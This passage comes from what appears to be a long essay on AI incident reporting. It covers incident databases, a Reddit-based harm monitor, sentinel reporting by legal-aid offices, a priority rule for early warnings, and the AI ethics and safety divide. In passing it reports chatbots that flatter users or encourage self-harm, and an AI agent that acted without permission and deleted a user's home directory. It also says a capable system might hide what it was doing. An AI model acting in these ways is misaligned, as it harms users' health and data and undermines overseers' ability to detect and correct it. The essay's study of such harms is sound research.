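Members of the public can also report incidents to California through a confidential website. The form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The required items do not include who was hurt. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot read the reports, which go to legislators and the governor and may have trade secrets blacked out. The state will publish a yearly summary starting in 2027.

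| System | Who usually has to notice the harm | Least serious harm that counts | Can the public read the reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A journalist | An alleged near miss | Yes |
| OECD monitor | A journalist | A plausible danger, listed as a hazard | Yes |
| EU duty under Article 73 | The system's provider | Serious harm, or a breach of rights law | No |
| California's law | A frontier developer | Mostly deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage | No, only a yearly summary |

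### How a small group's harm drops out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record that survives, and pass it to somebody who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition.

Harms to vulnerable groups can go unrecorded at every stage of reporting. Eubanks never learned whether an algorithm had flagged her family's insurance claims, so she could not have confidently reported an AI incident. Maryland police did not disclose that software had picked out Kimberlee Williams. California kept no record of who gave up claiming aid because of the finger scanners. In each case, a lack of reports would have been poor evidence that nobody was harmed.

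Losses multiply across the six filters. Suppose 80 percent of one group's harms pass each filter, but only 50 percent of another group's do. The database would record about 26 percent of the first group's harms and 1.6 percent of the second's. Even if the second group suffered four times as many harms, it would appear only about a quarter as often as the first. A researcher comparing the two totals would think the second group was safer.

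Incident databases built from news reports miss harms that journalists haven't found, and prisons and border agencies can keep evidence hidden. Under the EU's AI Act, police, migration and border authorities will list their high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU's register. In the United States, much of what outsiders know about ICE's face-scanning apps comes from internal emails and documents that journalists obtained.

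Another fault of thresholds based on deaths or money is that a harm often crosses them only after it has spread. Robodebt's demands averaged roughly A$4,100 a person, so a single debt would have looked catastrophic only to the person who had to pay it. (California's law would not have covered Robodebt anyway, because the scheme used no frontier model.) A high threshold makes sense for a law about catastrophes, but it cannot provide early warning of harms that begin with a few people.

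### Who appears in incident data

Vulnerable groups do appear in AI incident records. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) sorted 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database by the kind of person harmed. Members of the public going about ordinary life appeared in 39 percent, users of the product in 35 percent and vulnerable people in 34 percent, with some incidents in more than one group. The paper counted people as vulnerable if they were harmed because of a characteristic such as age, race or poverty. An earlier summary of the database, in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, found that most recorded harms fell unevenly across the population. Of those harms, 30 percent fell unevenly by race and 19 percent by sex.

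These percentages don't show how many incidents are missing. The 34 percent could mean that journalists cover harms to vulnerable people well, or that vulnerable people suffer most AI harms and journalists miss most of those harms. The locations of incidents are better evidence of what is missing. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9 percent of the incidents in another collection, AIAAIC, took place in the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's people. Most of that gap probably comes from reliance on English-language news, though Americans also use a lot of AI.

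Harms to children reach AI incident databases only through adults. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children from three databases, and the source was always a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, never a child. The study adds that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, seldom produce a single event that anyone could report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, likewise says its data probably miss many harms to less visible communities.

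Even a good record of incidents may not prompt anyone to act. Editors of the AI Incident Database tag some reports as official responses from the companies and agencies involved, but Richards and colleagues found that only about 3 percent of the tagged reports were. They also found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI got more substantial replies than individual users did.

One of the strongest reactions in the data followed a 2023 incident at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where fake nude images of girls circulated among students. Deepfake pornography had been in the news for almost six years by then and had mostly harmed women with little legal protection. Westfield is a wealthy suburb, so the harm had now reached families whom politicians listen to. Parents organised meetings and pressed the school to respond, and police investigated although nobody had recovered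 the images. One of the girls later campaigned for the federal law of May 2025 against publishing such images.

### Counting the people exposed

Reported incidents can rise because a system has become more dangerous, more people use it, or journalists have become more interested. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these explanations for incidents involving chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They asked how often a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when a user sought support.

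| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times as many |
| Separate individual incidents among them | 1 | 3 | 3 times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | Down by nearly half |

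Estimates by Mengesha and colleagues suggest that chatbot conversations became safer while the total number of bad responses grew. Someone who read only the OECD's entries would have concluded that chatbots were rapidly becoming more dangerous. The estimates are rough, because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots and take the rate of bad responses from tests that OpenAI had deliberately made difficult. The researchers' model gave a weight of 59 percent to the conclusion that harm per conversation fell while use grew.

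An average can also hide rising harm to the group that matters most for early warning. The overall share of harmful conversations could fall even as conversations became more dangerous for teenagers on companion apps, if they became safer for enough adults. Mengesha and colleagues suggest studying teenagers separately. They also acknowledge that their method will not discover new kinds of harm, since an analyst has to name a harm before counting it.

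### Complaints on Reddit

People often complain online long before a journalist writes about their problem. In October 2026, Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, published an attempt to turn such complaints on Reddit into a monitoring system. They chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm and collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026. Google's Gemini model picked out 575,000 that described harm from AI or distress about it, and summarised each one. It then reduced the summaries to short concepts, merged those that overlapped, and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories and 47 subcategories.

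Frustration with AI products was the largest category, at 45 percent of the posts. False or invented answers made up 16 percent and psychological distress 14 percent, though one post could have several labels. Within the category for bias and unfairness, the largest subcategory came from gig workers such as delivery drivers, who described the algorithms that set their pay as deceptive and unpredictable. The researchers compared their categories with an expert list from MIT, which had no equivalent for the gig workers' complaints. Under Doctorow's theory, these complaints are an early warning for better-paid workers.

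The method's main advantage is that it can pick up harms quickly. When OpenAI replaced an older ChatGPT model in August 2025, posts from people grieving for it as a lost companion increased within days. Reports of AI agents acting without permission rose sharply in early 2026, soon after companies released agents that could control a user's computer. In one case, an agent deleted an entire home directory while the user was away.

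The model sorted posts less accurately than the researchers' figures suggest. They checked 50 posts that it had labelled as AI harm and 50 that it had rejected. Only 35 of the 50 labelled posts were about AI harm, so perhaps 170,000 of the 575,000 posts it kept were not. Only one of the 50 rejected posts was relevant, and the researchers calculated from this that the model caught 97 percent of relevant posts. But it rejected about nine times as many posts as it kept. If one in 50 of all the rejected posts was relevant, the model missed around 100,000 and caught only about 80 percent. A single error is too little evidence for a firm estimate, but the true figure is probably below 97 percent.

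Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Their method narrows the sample further because it included only posts that mentioned AI explicitly. The model would have rejected a post from a woman who knew that her benefits had been cut but not that AI was involved. A forum for prisoners' families would seldom have had a high enough share of AI complaints to be among the 1,000 forums selected. Only the most common concepts shaped the categories, so a new harm to a few hundred people could easily have been grouped under a broader heading. The study also does not show whether complaints on Reddit predict later harm to other people.

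### A better record of the Arkansas care cuts

A database entry usually describes what happened and which companies were involved. A record meant for early warning also needs to help readers judge whether the harm will reach anyone else. The cuts to home care in Arkansas are a good test case because something similar later happened to older patients with private Medicare plans. A record of the Arkansas cuts might have looked like this at the end of 2016.

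| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who was harmed, and how? | Disabled and older people on public health insurance. An algorithm cut their hours of home care, in Tammy Dobbs's case from 56 a week to 32. |
| Why this group first? | Mainly because they could not refuse the system. A cut also injures them more, since many can't get out of bed alone. |
| How many people does the system assess? | Unknown; ask the state. |
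| Who else uses it? | Other states use assessment tools from the same research group. Private insurers use different software to predict how much care patients need. |
| What holds it back elsewhere? | Patients have a right to appeal, but few do. Cost is no barrier, because cutting care saves money. |
| When should someone look again? | In a year, or sooner if another state adopts the algorithm or a large insurer buys a company that makes similar predictions. |

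The answer about appeals would have been the most useful, because it shows that the right to appeal rarely protected patients with private insurance. The last answer could have prompted a review in 2020, when UnitedHealth bought the company behind nH Predict and before the insurer's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay doubled. But the right trigger is easy to choose with hindsight. To test the form fairly, researchers would have to fill it in now for harms whose outcomes are still unknown, then check the answers years later.

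Each record should also give the date of the harm and the date when it became public. In Kimberlee Williams's case, those dates are about five years apart. Without both dates, a researcher can't tell whether a warning came late because the harm spread quickly or because nobody heard about it.

### Reports from legal-aid offices and clinics

Legal Aid of Arkansas noticed the problem early. In 2016, one of its lawyers, Kevin De Liban, began getting calls from clients whose care hours had suddenly fallen. The office sued, and the case revealed that the software mishandled cerebral palsy, which Dobbs has. In 2018, a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the software. Dobbs and her nurse could not have found the error by themselves, but the office could see a shared problem because it heard from many clients.

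Public health officials already use this kind of sentinel reporting for influenza. They ask a fixed set of family doctors to count patients with flu-like symptoms each week, without waiting for laboratory tests. A network for AI harms could work in the same way, with legal-aid offices, welfare advisers and health clinics reporting a few numbers every month:

1. How many clients did the office see?
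2. How many had lost money, care, work or liberty through a decision that nobody could explain to them?
3. Which agency or company made each decision?

The second question doesn't mention AI, because clients often don't know whether a computer was involved. An investigator would have to find that out, and could ask the agency what had changed. The first question provides the count of people that news-based databases lack, though it covers only the office's clients, not everyone exposed. An office should report even when it has no such cases, so that researchers can distinguish a month without cases from a missing report. As with New York's dead birds, the network should compare each office's numbers with that office's past numbers.

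A network of offices that tracks monthly counts of AI incidents would raise false alarms. Suppose it has 40 offices, and each office's monthly count passes the alarm level by chance 1 percent of the time. The network would then raise about five false alarms a year. If two new harms occurred each year and the network caught both, only about two alarms in seven would be real. Raising the level so that counts passed it by chance only 0.1 percent of the time would cut false alarms to about one every two years, but the network might then miss one of the two harms. The lower level seems better if the first response is just a phone call to other offices. A public warning would need stronger evidence, since a mistaken one could frighten people away from benefits they need.

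Privacy is harder to protect in small groups. In a rural county, the description "a woman with cerebral palsy whose care was cut" may be enough for neighbours to identify her. Statisticians often hide counts below five for this reason, but doing so would also hide the first cases of a new harm in a small group. The network's staff could see the small numbers and publish only combined totals. Rowe and colleagues took a similar precaution by releasing summaries of Reddit posts instead of the originals. Immigrants would need a stronger guarantee that their details could not reach ICE. Many would reasonably doubt a promise after at least 27 states handed over data about food stamp recipients. The safest course is for offices to send no names.

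Reporting incidents would add to the work of legal-aid staff who already have too much. The Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money to American legal-aid offices, estimated in 2022 that people on low incomes got no help or not enough with 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. Filling out forms would take time away from clients, so whoever wants the data should pay for it. Because so many problems get little or no legal help, even a well-run network would hear from only a fraction of the people harmed. Federal rules also bar offices funded by the Corporation from suing on behalf of prisoners and from representing most undocumented immigrants, so the network would also need law-school clinics and privately funded groups to learn about prisons and border agencies.

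## What early-warning value should count for in setting priorities

Charities, regulators and legal-aid offices can't act on every harm they learn about, so they have to decide which to tackle first. Someone who thinks harms tend to spread will want to give extra weight to those that could reach many more people. A simple rule shows how much extra:

Priority = harm now suffered + (chance of spread × later harm × share that early action would prevent)

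The part in brackets, the early-warning value, multiplies a probability by a consequence. This product is one of four meanings of "risk" that Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. In her example, a chatbot has a 1 percent chance of giving wrong medical advice and the average liability claim costs $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. The rule also includes the share of harm that early action would prevent, because people have no reason to hurry if they could stop the harm just as well later.

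Under this rule, harm that spreads from one vulnerable group to another counts in full. Australia's Robodebt affected about ten times as many people as MiDAS falsely accused in Michigan, and their losses matter as much as the same losses would to wealthier people.

### Two invented harms

Suppose one program wrongly cuts the home care of 1,000 disabled people, and another pays 20,000 delivery workers a few days late. A charity with enough staff to take on only one case scores each late payment as 1 point of harm and each loss of care as 100.

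| | Care cuts | Late pay |
|---|---|---|
| Harm now suffered | 100,000 points | 20,000 points |
| Chance of spread | 5% | 60% |
| Later harm if it spreads | 400,000 points | 500,000 points |
| Share that early action would prevent | 50% | 40% |
| Early-warning value | 10,000 points | 120,000 points |
| Priority | 110,000 points | 140,000 points |

Late pay comes first because it has a 60 percent chance of spreading, although it does only a fifth as much harm today as the care cuts. If that chance were below 45 percent, the care cuts would come first. At 20 percent, late pay's priority would fall to 60,000 points, far below that of the care cuts.

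Nobody can estimate the chance of spread that precisely. Of the nine policing methods that came from colonies, wars and Northern Ireland, four (44 percent) went on to harm some people with ordinary protection. Including sideways spread raises the count to seven (78 percent). The charity would narrowly choose the care cuts at 44 percent and clearly choose late pay at 78 percent. The nine cases are also a poor sample, because historians tend to remember methods that spread. The charity would do better to publish the 45 percent tipping point than a single score, because its critics could more easily debate whether the chance is above or below that point than agree on an exact number.

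### Telling people that they may be next

Small groups rarely have enough votes or money to stop a harm by themselves, but a warning can bring in people who would not otherwise have paid attention. Britain's digital identity plan, which would have applied to citizens, drew far more objections than the American rule on photographing non-citizens at the border. When fake nude images reached a school in a wealthy New Jersey suburb, parents there received a response that earlier deepfake victims had not received.

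People also have a good claim to know about a danger they face, whether or not the warning helps the first victims, and this is a reason to make warnings accurate. A campaigner who tells everyone that they will be harmed next, when the chance is 5 percent, may win support now but find it harder to win next time.

### Using victims as evidence

Some people object that treating harms as early warnings uses victims as instruments, like the miner's canary. On their view, Dorothy Allen's trouble with her benefit card mattered because it was bad for her, and would have mattered just as much if Eubanks had learned nothing from it.

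Observers can have a reason to let a harm continue. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched about 400 Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the untreated disease progressed, which it could learn only while the men stayed ill. It continued to withhold treatment after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s.

Learning from someone's suffering does not have to wrong them. A doctor who treats a cholera patient and then has the local well tested uses the illness as evidence without wronging the patient. The priority rule likewise counts the present harm in full and then adds the early-warning value. It does not justify delaying help to learn more.

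Officials can treat early harms as warnings and still neglect the first victims. Britain's DNA deletions and the Israeli court's limits on phone tracking did nothing for the people harmed first, yet an official who cared only about preventing wider harm would call both complete successes. Officials can check for this neglect by asking whether a proposed remedy would still help the first group if the harm never spread.

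### Harms that will never spread

Software that picks out speakers of a minority language for questioning may never threaten anyone else. Campaigners who argue only from the danger to the wider public then have no argument for protecting the people it does harm. The priority rule largely avoids this problem, because a harm with no chance of spreading keeps its full score for present suffering.

The rule does not fully avoid this problem. It adds up points, so enough late payments will outweigh any number of people who can't get out of bed. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes a technician, Jones, who is trapped in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue Jones however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering.

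People who agree with Scanlon can set aside part of the budget for the gravest present harms and use the rule to divide the rest. Some harms will then spread that the reserved money could have stopped. That seems acceptable, because the present suffering is certain and the chance of spread is usually a guess.

### Interest convergence

Allies who join a cause because they fear for themselves may leave when the fear passes. Derrick Bell, a Harvard law professor, proposed a general theory of such alliances in *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma* (1980). He argued that Black people's interest in racial equality "will be accommodated only when it converges with the interests of whites". He added that even then, courts would not grant a remedy that threatened the superior status of middle- and upper-class whites.

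Bell's main case was the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated public schools. Black families had been challenging such schools for about a hundred years, and courts had at most ordered officials to make the separate schools equal. Since the harm to the children was long-standing, Bell looked for what had changed by 1954 and found three ways that ending segregation would benefit white people in power. It would help the United States compete with communist countries for support in Asia and Africa, reassure Black Americans who had come back from the Second World War to discrimination and violence, and remove an obstacle to industry in the South.

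Bell granted that some white people had opposed segregation simply because it was wrong, as some had opposed slavery, but there were too few of them to bring about the change. This supports campaigners who appeal to self-interest, but later events do not. By the 1970s, the Court was stressing local control of schools, and in 1974 it limited judges' power to combine a mostly Black city district with its white suburbs. When Bell wrote, the 1954 ruling was still in force but by then did little for most Black children, who still went to racially isolated and inferior schools.

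Bell admitted that his three benefits might not seem enough to prove what moved the judges. His theory also depends on what counts as an interest, a question that Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has taken up. If a wish to have a clear conscience is an interest, then every reform serves one and the theory can't be wrong. In *Trying to Save the White Man's Soul*, Johnson replies to Bell that white and Black Americans have "perpetually convergent interests", one spiritual and one democratic. Césaire similarly wrote that colonisers degrade themselves. If Johnson is right, white people have a reason to oppose racism even when it will never be directed at them. But people can have an interest without feeling it, and Bell was explaining what had moved courts and politicians.

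Campaigners can partly protect themselves by using the short period when interests coincide to win lasting gains, such as funding, inspectors and a right to sue for the people harmed first. The school cases show that a legal principle alone is not enough. Bell suggested that Black families might gain more from improving existing schools, integrated or not.

### Race in AI safety research

Setting priorities is even harder when the feared later harm is a catastrophe for all humanity. AI researchers have largely divided into two fields. AI ethics studies harms such as discrimination and unaccountable decisions, mostly from systems already in use. AI safety focuses on whether people can keep highly capable systems under control. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83.1 percent of the collaborations in their network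 of authors stayed within one field.

In November 2026, Silva and Oduro argued in *Whose Safety?* that AI can't be safe while researchers leave anti-Black racism unaddressed. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences had accepted between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, overtaking the number of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, six of them only in passing, and none named Black communities. About 11 percent of safety papers mentioned any harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers.

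The figure of eight is weaker evidence than it seems. Silva and Oduro defined safety so narrowly that most work on social bias in language models was classed as ethics, and they acknowledge that this produced part of their result. The number of safety papers mentioning race also depends on that definition, because most papers on racial bias in chatbots would have been classed as ethics and left out of the count. Silva and Oduro nevertheless present this number as a check that doesn't depend on the categories.

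Their count of the words used in papers is better evidence. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three used safety terms to describe the racial harm. Some of the others found that filters and training meant to make AI less harmful had harmed minority users, especially speakers of African American English. A safety team that never reads such papers could miss a fault in its own work.

Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on whose harm is at stake. Their data fit that explanation, but the papers' technical subject matter could also explain the data. Only 28 of the safety papers were about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three quarters were about how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them, and such papers may mention neither race nor extinction. The study shows that safety researchers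 seldom examine racial harm, but not whether such harm is evidence about catastrophic risk.

### The view that extinction comes first

Many safety researchers think early-warning value should count for very little in setting priorities. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was asked in 2023 about present dangers such as biometric surveillance. He answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has said that being replaced by a more intelligent machine is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

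The priority rule can produce the same ranking. Suppose AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, and work done now would remove 1 percent of that risk. That work would save an expected 80,000 lives, far more than most present AI harms could match. Many researchers would call 1 in 1,000 too low. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. *Big bang, low bar* similarly objects to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged readers to stop talking about AI doomsday because AI poses risks today.

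The answer depends on numbers that nobody can check against experience. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the same work would save an expected eight lives. Kasirzadeh points out that data on unprecedented risks may be scarce or unreliable. This is a reason to distrust any exact score, but not a reason to treat the risk as zero.

Extinction may also differ in kind from other harms, because nobody would be left to compensate or to learn from the mistake. A sudden AI takeover would probably not start with prisoners or welfare claimants. If it reached everyone at once, the early-warning claim would not apply, and people worried about a takeover would do better to look for warning signs in tests of AI systems than in harms to these groups.

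This does not mean that present victims should wait. Roytburg and Miller use "deferred justice" to mean putting off equity until researchers have dealt with speculative future risks. Some risk of extinction will always remain, so a society that insisted on removing it first would never help present victims. Extra money also tends to achieve less as a field grows, so even someone who ranks extinction first has reason to fund some work on present harms too.

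### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh questions whether an AI catastrophe would have to be sudden. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller AI harms weaken institutions until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate. She contrasts this with what she calls the "decisive" hypothesis, the familiar picture in which a superintelligent system destroys humanity in one abrupt event.

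She illustrates it with an imagined world in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of earlier jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments struggling with crises at home fail to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

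If this is how a catastrophe would happen, some present harms are causes of it as well as signs, and reducing them would directly reduce the later risk. They are then more like Césaire's boomerang than Cohen's canary. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that today's AI could increase existential risk from other sources.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 shows how quickly a local crisis can become global. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel fast, but most economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that the damage is permanent. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that this is a reason to build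 better monitoring, with separate bodies watching each sector and sharing what they find, as financial regulators do.

Even if Kasirzadeh is right about the route, it does not follow that every harm to a marginal group adds to the danger. She says that not all social risks have existential implications. The harms in her story damage things that everyone relies on, such as the power supply and trust in the news. Cutting Tammy Dobbs's home care was a grave wrong, but it did not make Arkansas noticeably more likely to collapse. Anyone who gives a present harm extra priority on these grounds has to say which shared institution it weakens, and roughly how much.

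Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) make a more modest connection in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They call it a mistake to see the two sets of concerns as disconnected, because the research, policies and collaborations developed now could significantly affect what happens later. They also think that people working on present problems could use the forecasting and contingency planning of those working on long-term ones. Institutions provide this link. For example, inspectors who learn to examine benefit software may later be able to examine far more powerful systems, even if nothing in the benefit software indicated what was coming.

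### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Critics of the safety field often say that talk of extinction distracts from people AI is hurting today. In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter.

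Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which they still thought more likely. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines did lower people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter, by 0.42 points out of 10, but this just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

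These experiments are good tests of how a few headlines affect readers within minutes. But the critics often complain about money and political agendas, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists among the questions that the experiments leave open. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), for example, says that the schools of thought behind much work on long-term risk receive "outsized resources". AlgorithmWatch is a campaign group that competes for the same donors, so it has a stake in saying this, though it may be right.

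In Silva and Oduro's counts, safety's share of conference papers grew about thirteenfold, while ethics' share held steady at roughly 5 to 7 percent and the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled. These counts suggest that safety research did not shrink ethics research, although ethics research might have grown faster without it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) adds that people can easily mistake the cause of such trends, since ChatGPT's success could explain both the surge of investment in AI and the increase in worry about extinction.

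### Which harms share a cause

People who want to work on both kinds of risk at once can look for problems that AI ethics and AI safety share. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields. About 95 percent did not engage with the other field in any depth, but both fields worked on systems that nobody can interpret, badly specified goals, malicious use and weak regulation. The table applies the search for shared problems to harms that have already happened.

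| Present harm | Main cause | Feared larger harm | Same cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that encourage suicidal or deluded users | Training towards people's ratings, a poor stand-in for what is good for them | A highly capable system that pursues the wrong goal | Yes |
| Fake sexual images of women and girls | Software that anyone can copy and misuse | Use of AI to design biological weapons | Partly |
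| Face scanning of crowds | Cheap surveillance with few legal limits | A government that nobody can remove | Partly |
| False face matches among Black women | Higher similarity scores for some groups, perhaps from too few training photographs | None of those above | No |
| Robodebt's false debts | Faulty arithmetic, and officials who ignored objections | Loss of control over advanced AI | Only the ignored objections |

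The chatbot case most closely resembles the broader harm it might warn of. A company that rewards a model for pleasing people may get a model that pleases them even when this harms their health, and safety researchers fear the same mistake with much more capable systems. However, anyone who reads the conversation can see a chatbot flattering its user, whereas a more capable system might hide what it was doing, so a remedy that works on flattery might fail there.

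The problem in the Arkansas care cuts was mostly secrecy, rather than software that nobody could interpret. Once Legal Aid of Arkansas took the state to court, people could find out what the software did wrong. With a large modern model, a company can hand over everything it has and still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

When a harm to a vulnerable group shares a cause with broader harms, that adds to its priority only if the remedy addresses the cause. Parental controls on ChatGPT don't change the training that produces flattery, but changing that training might also teach researchers something about controlling more capable systems. The Australian government owed Robodebt's victims refunds even though paying them did nothing to make advanced AI safer.
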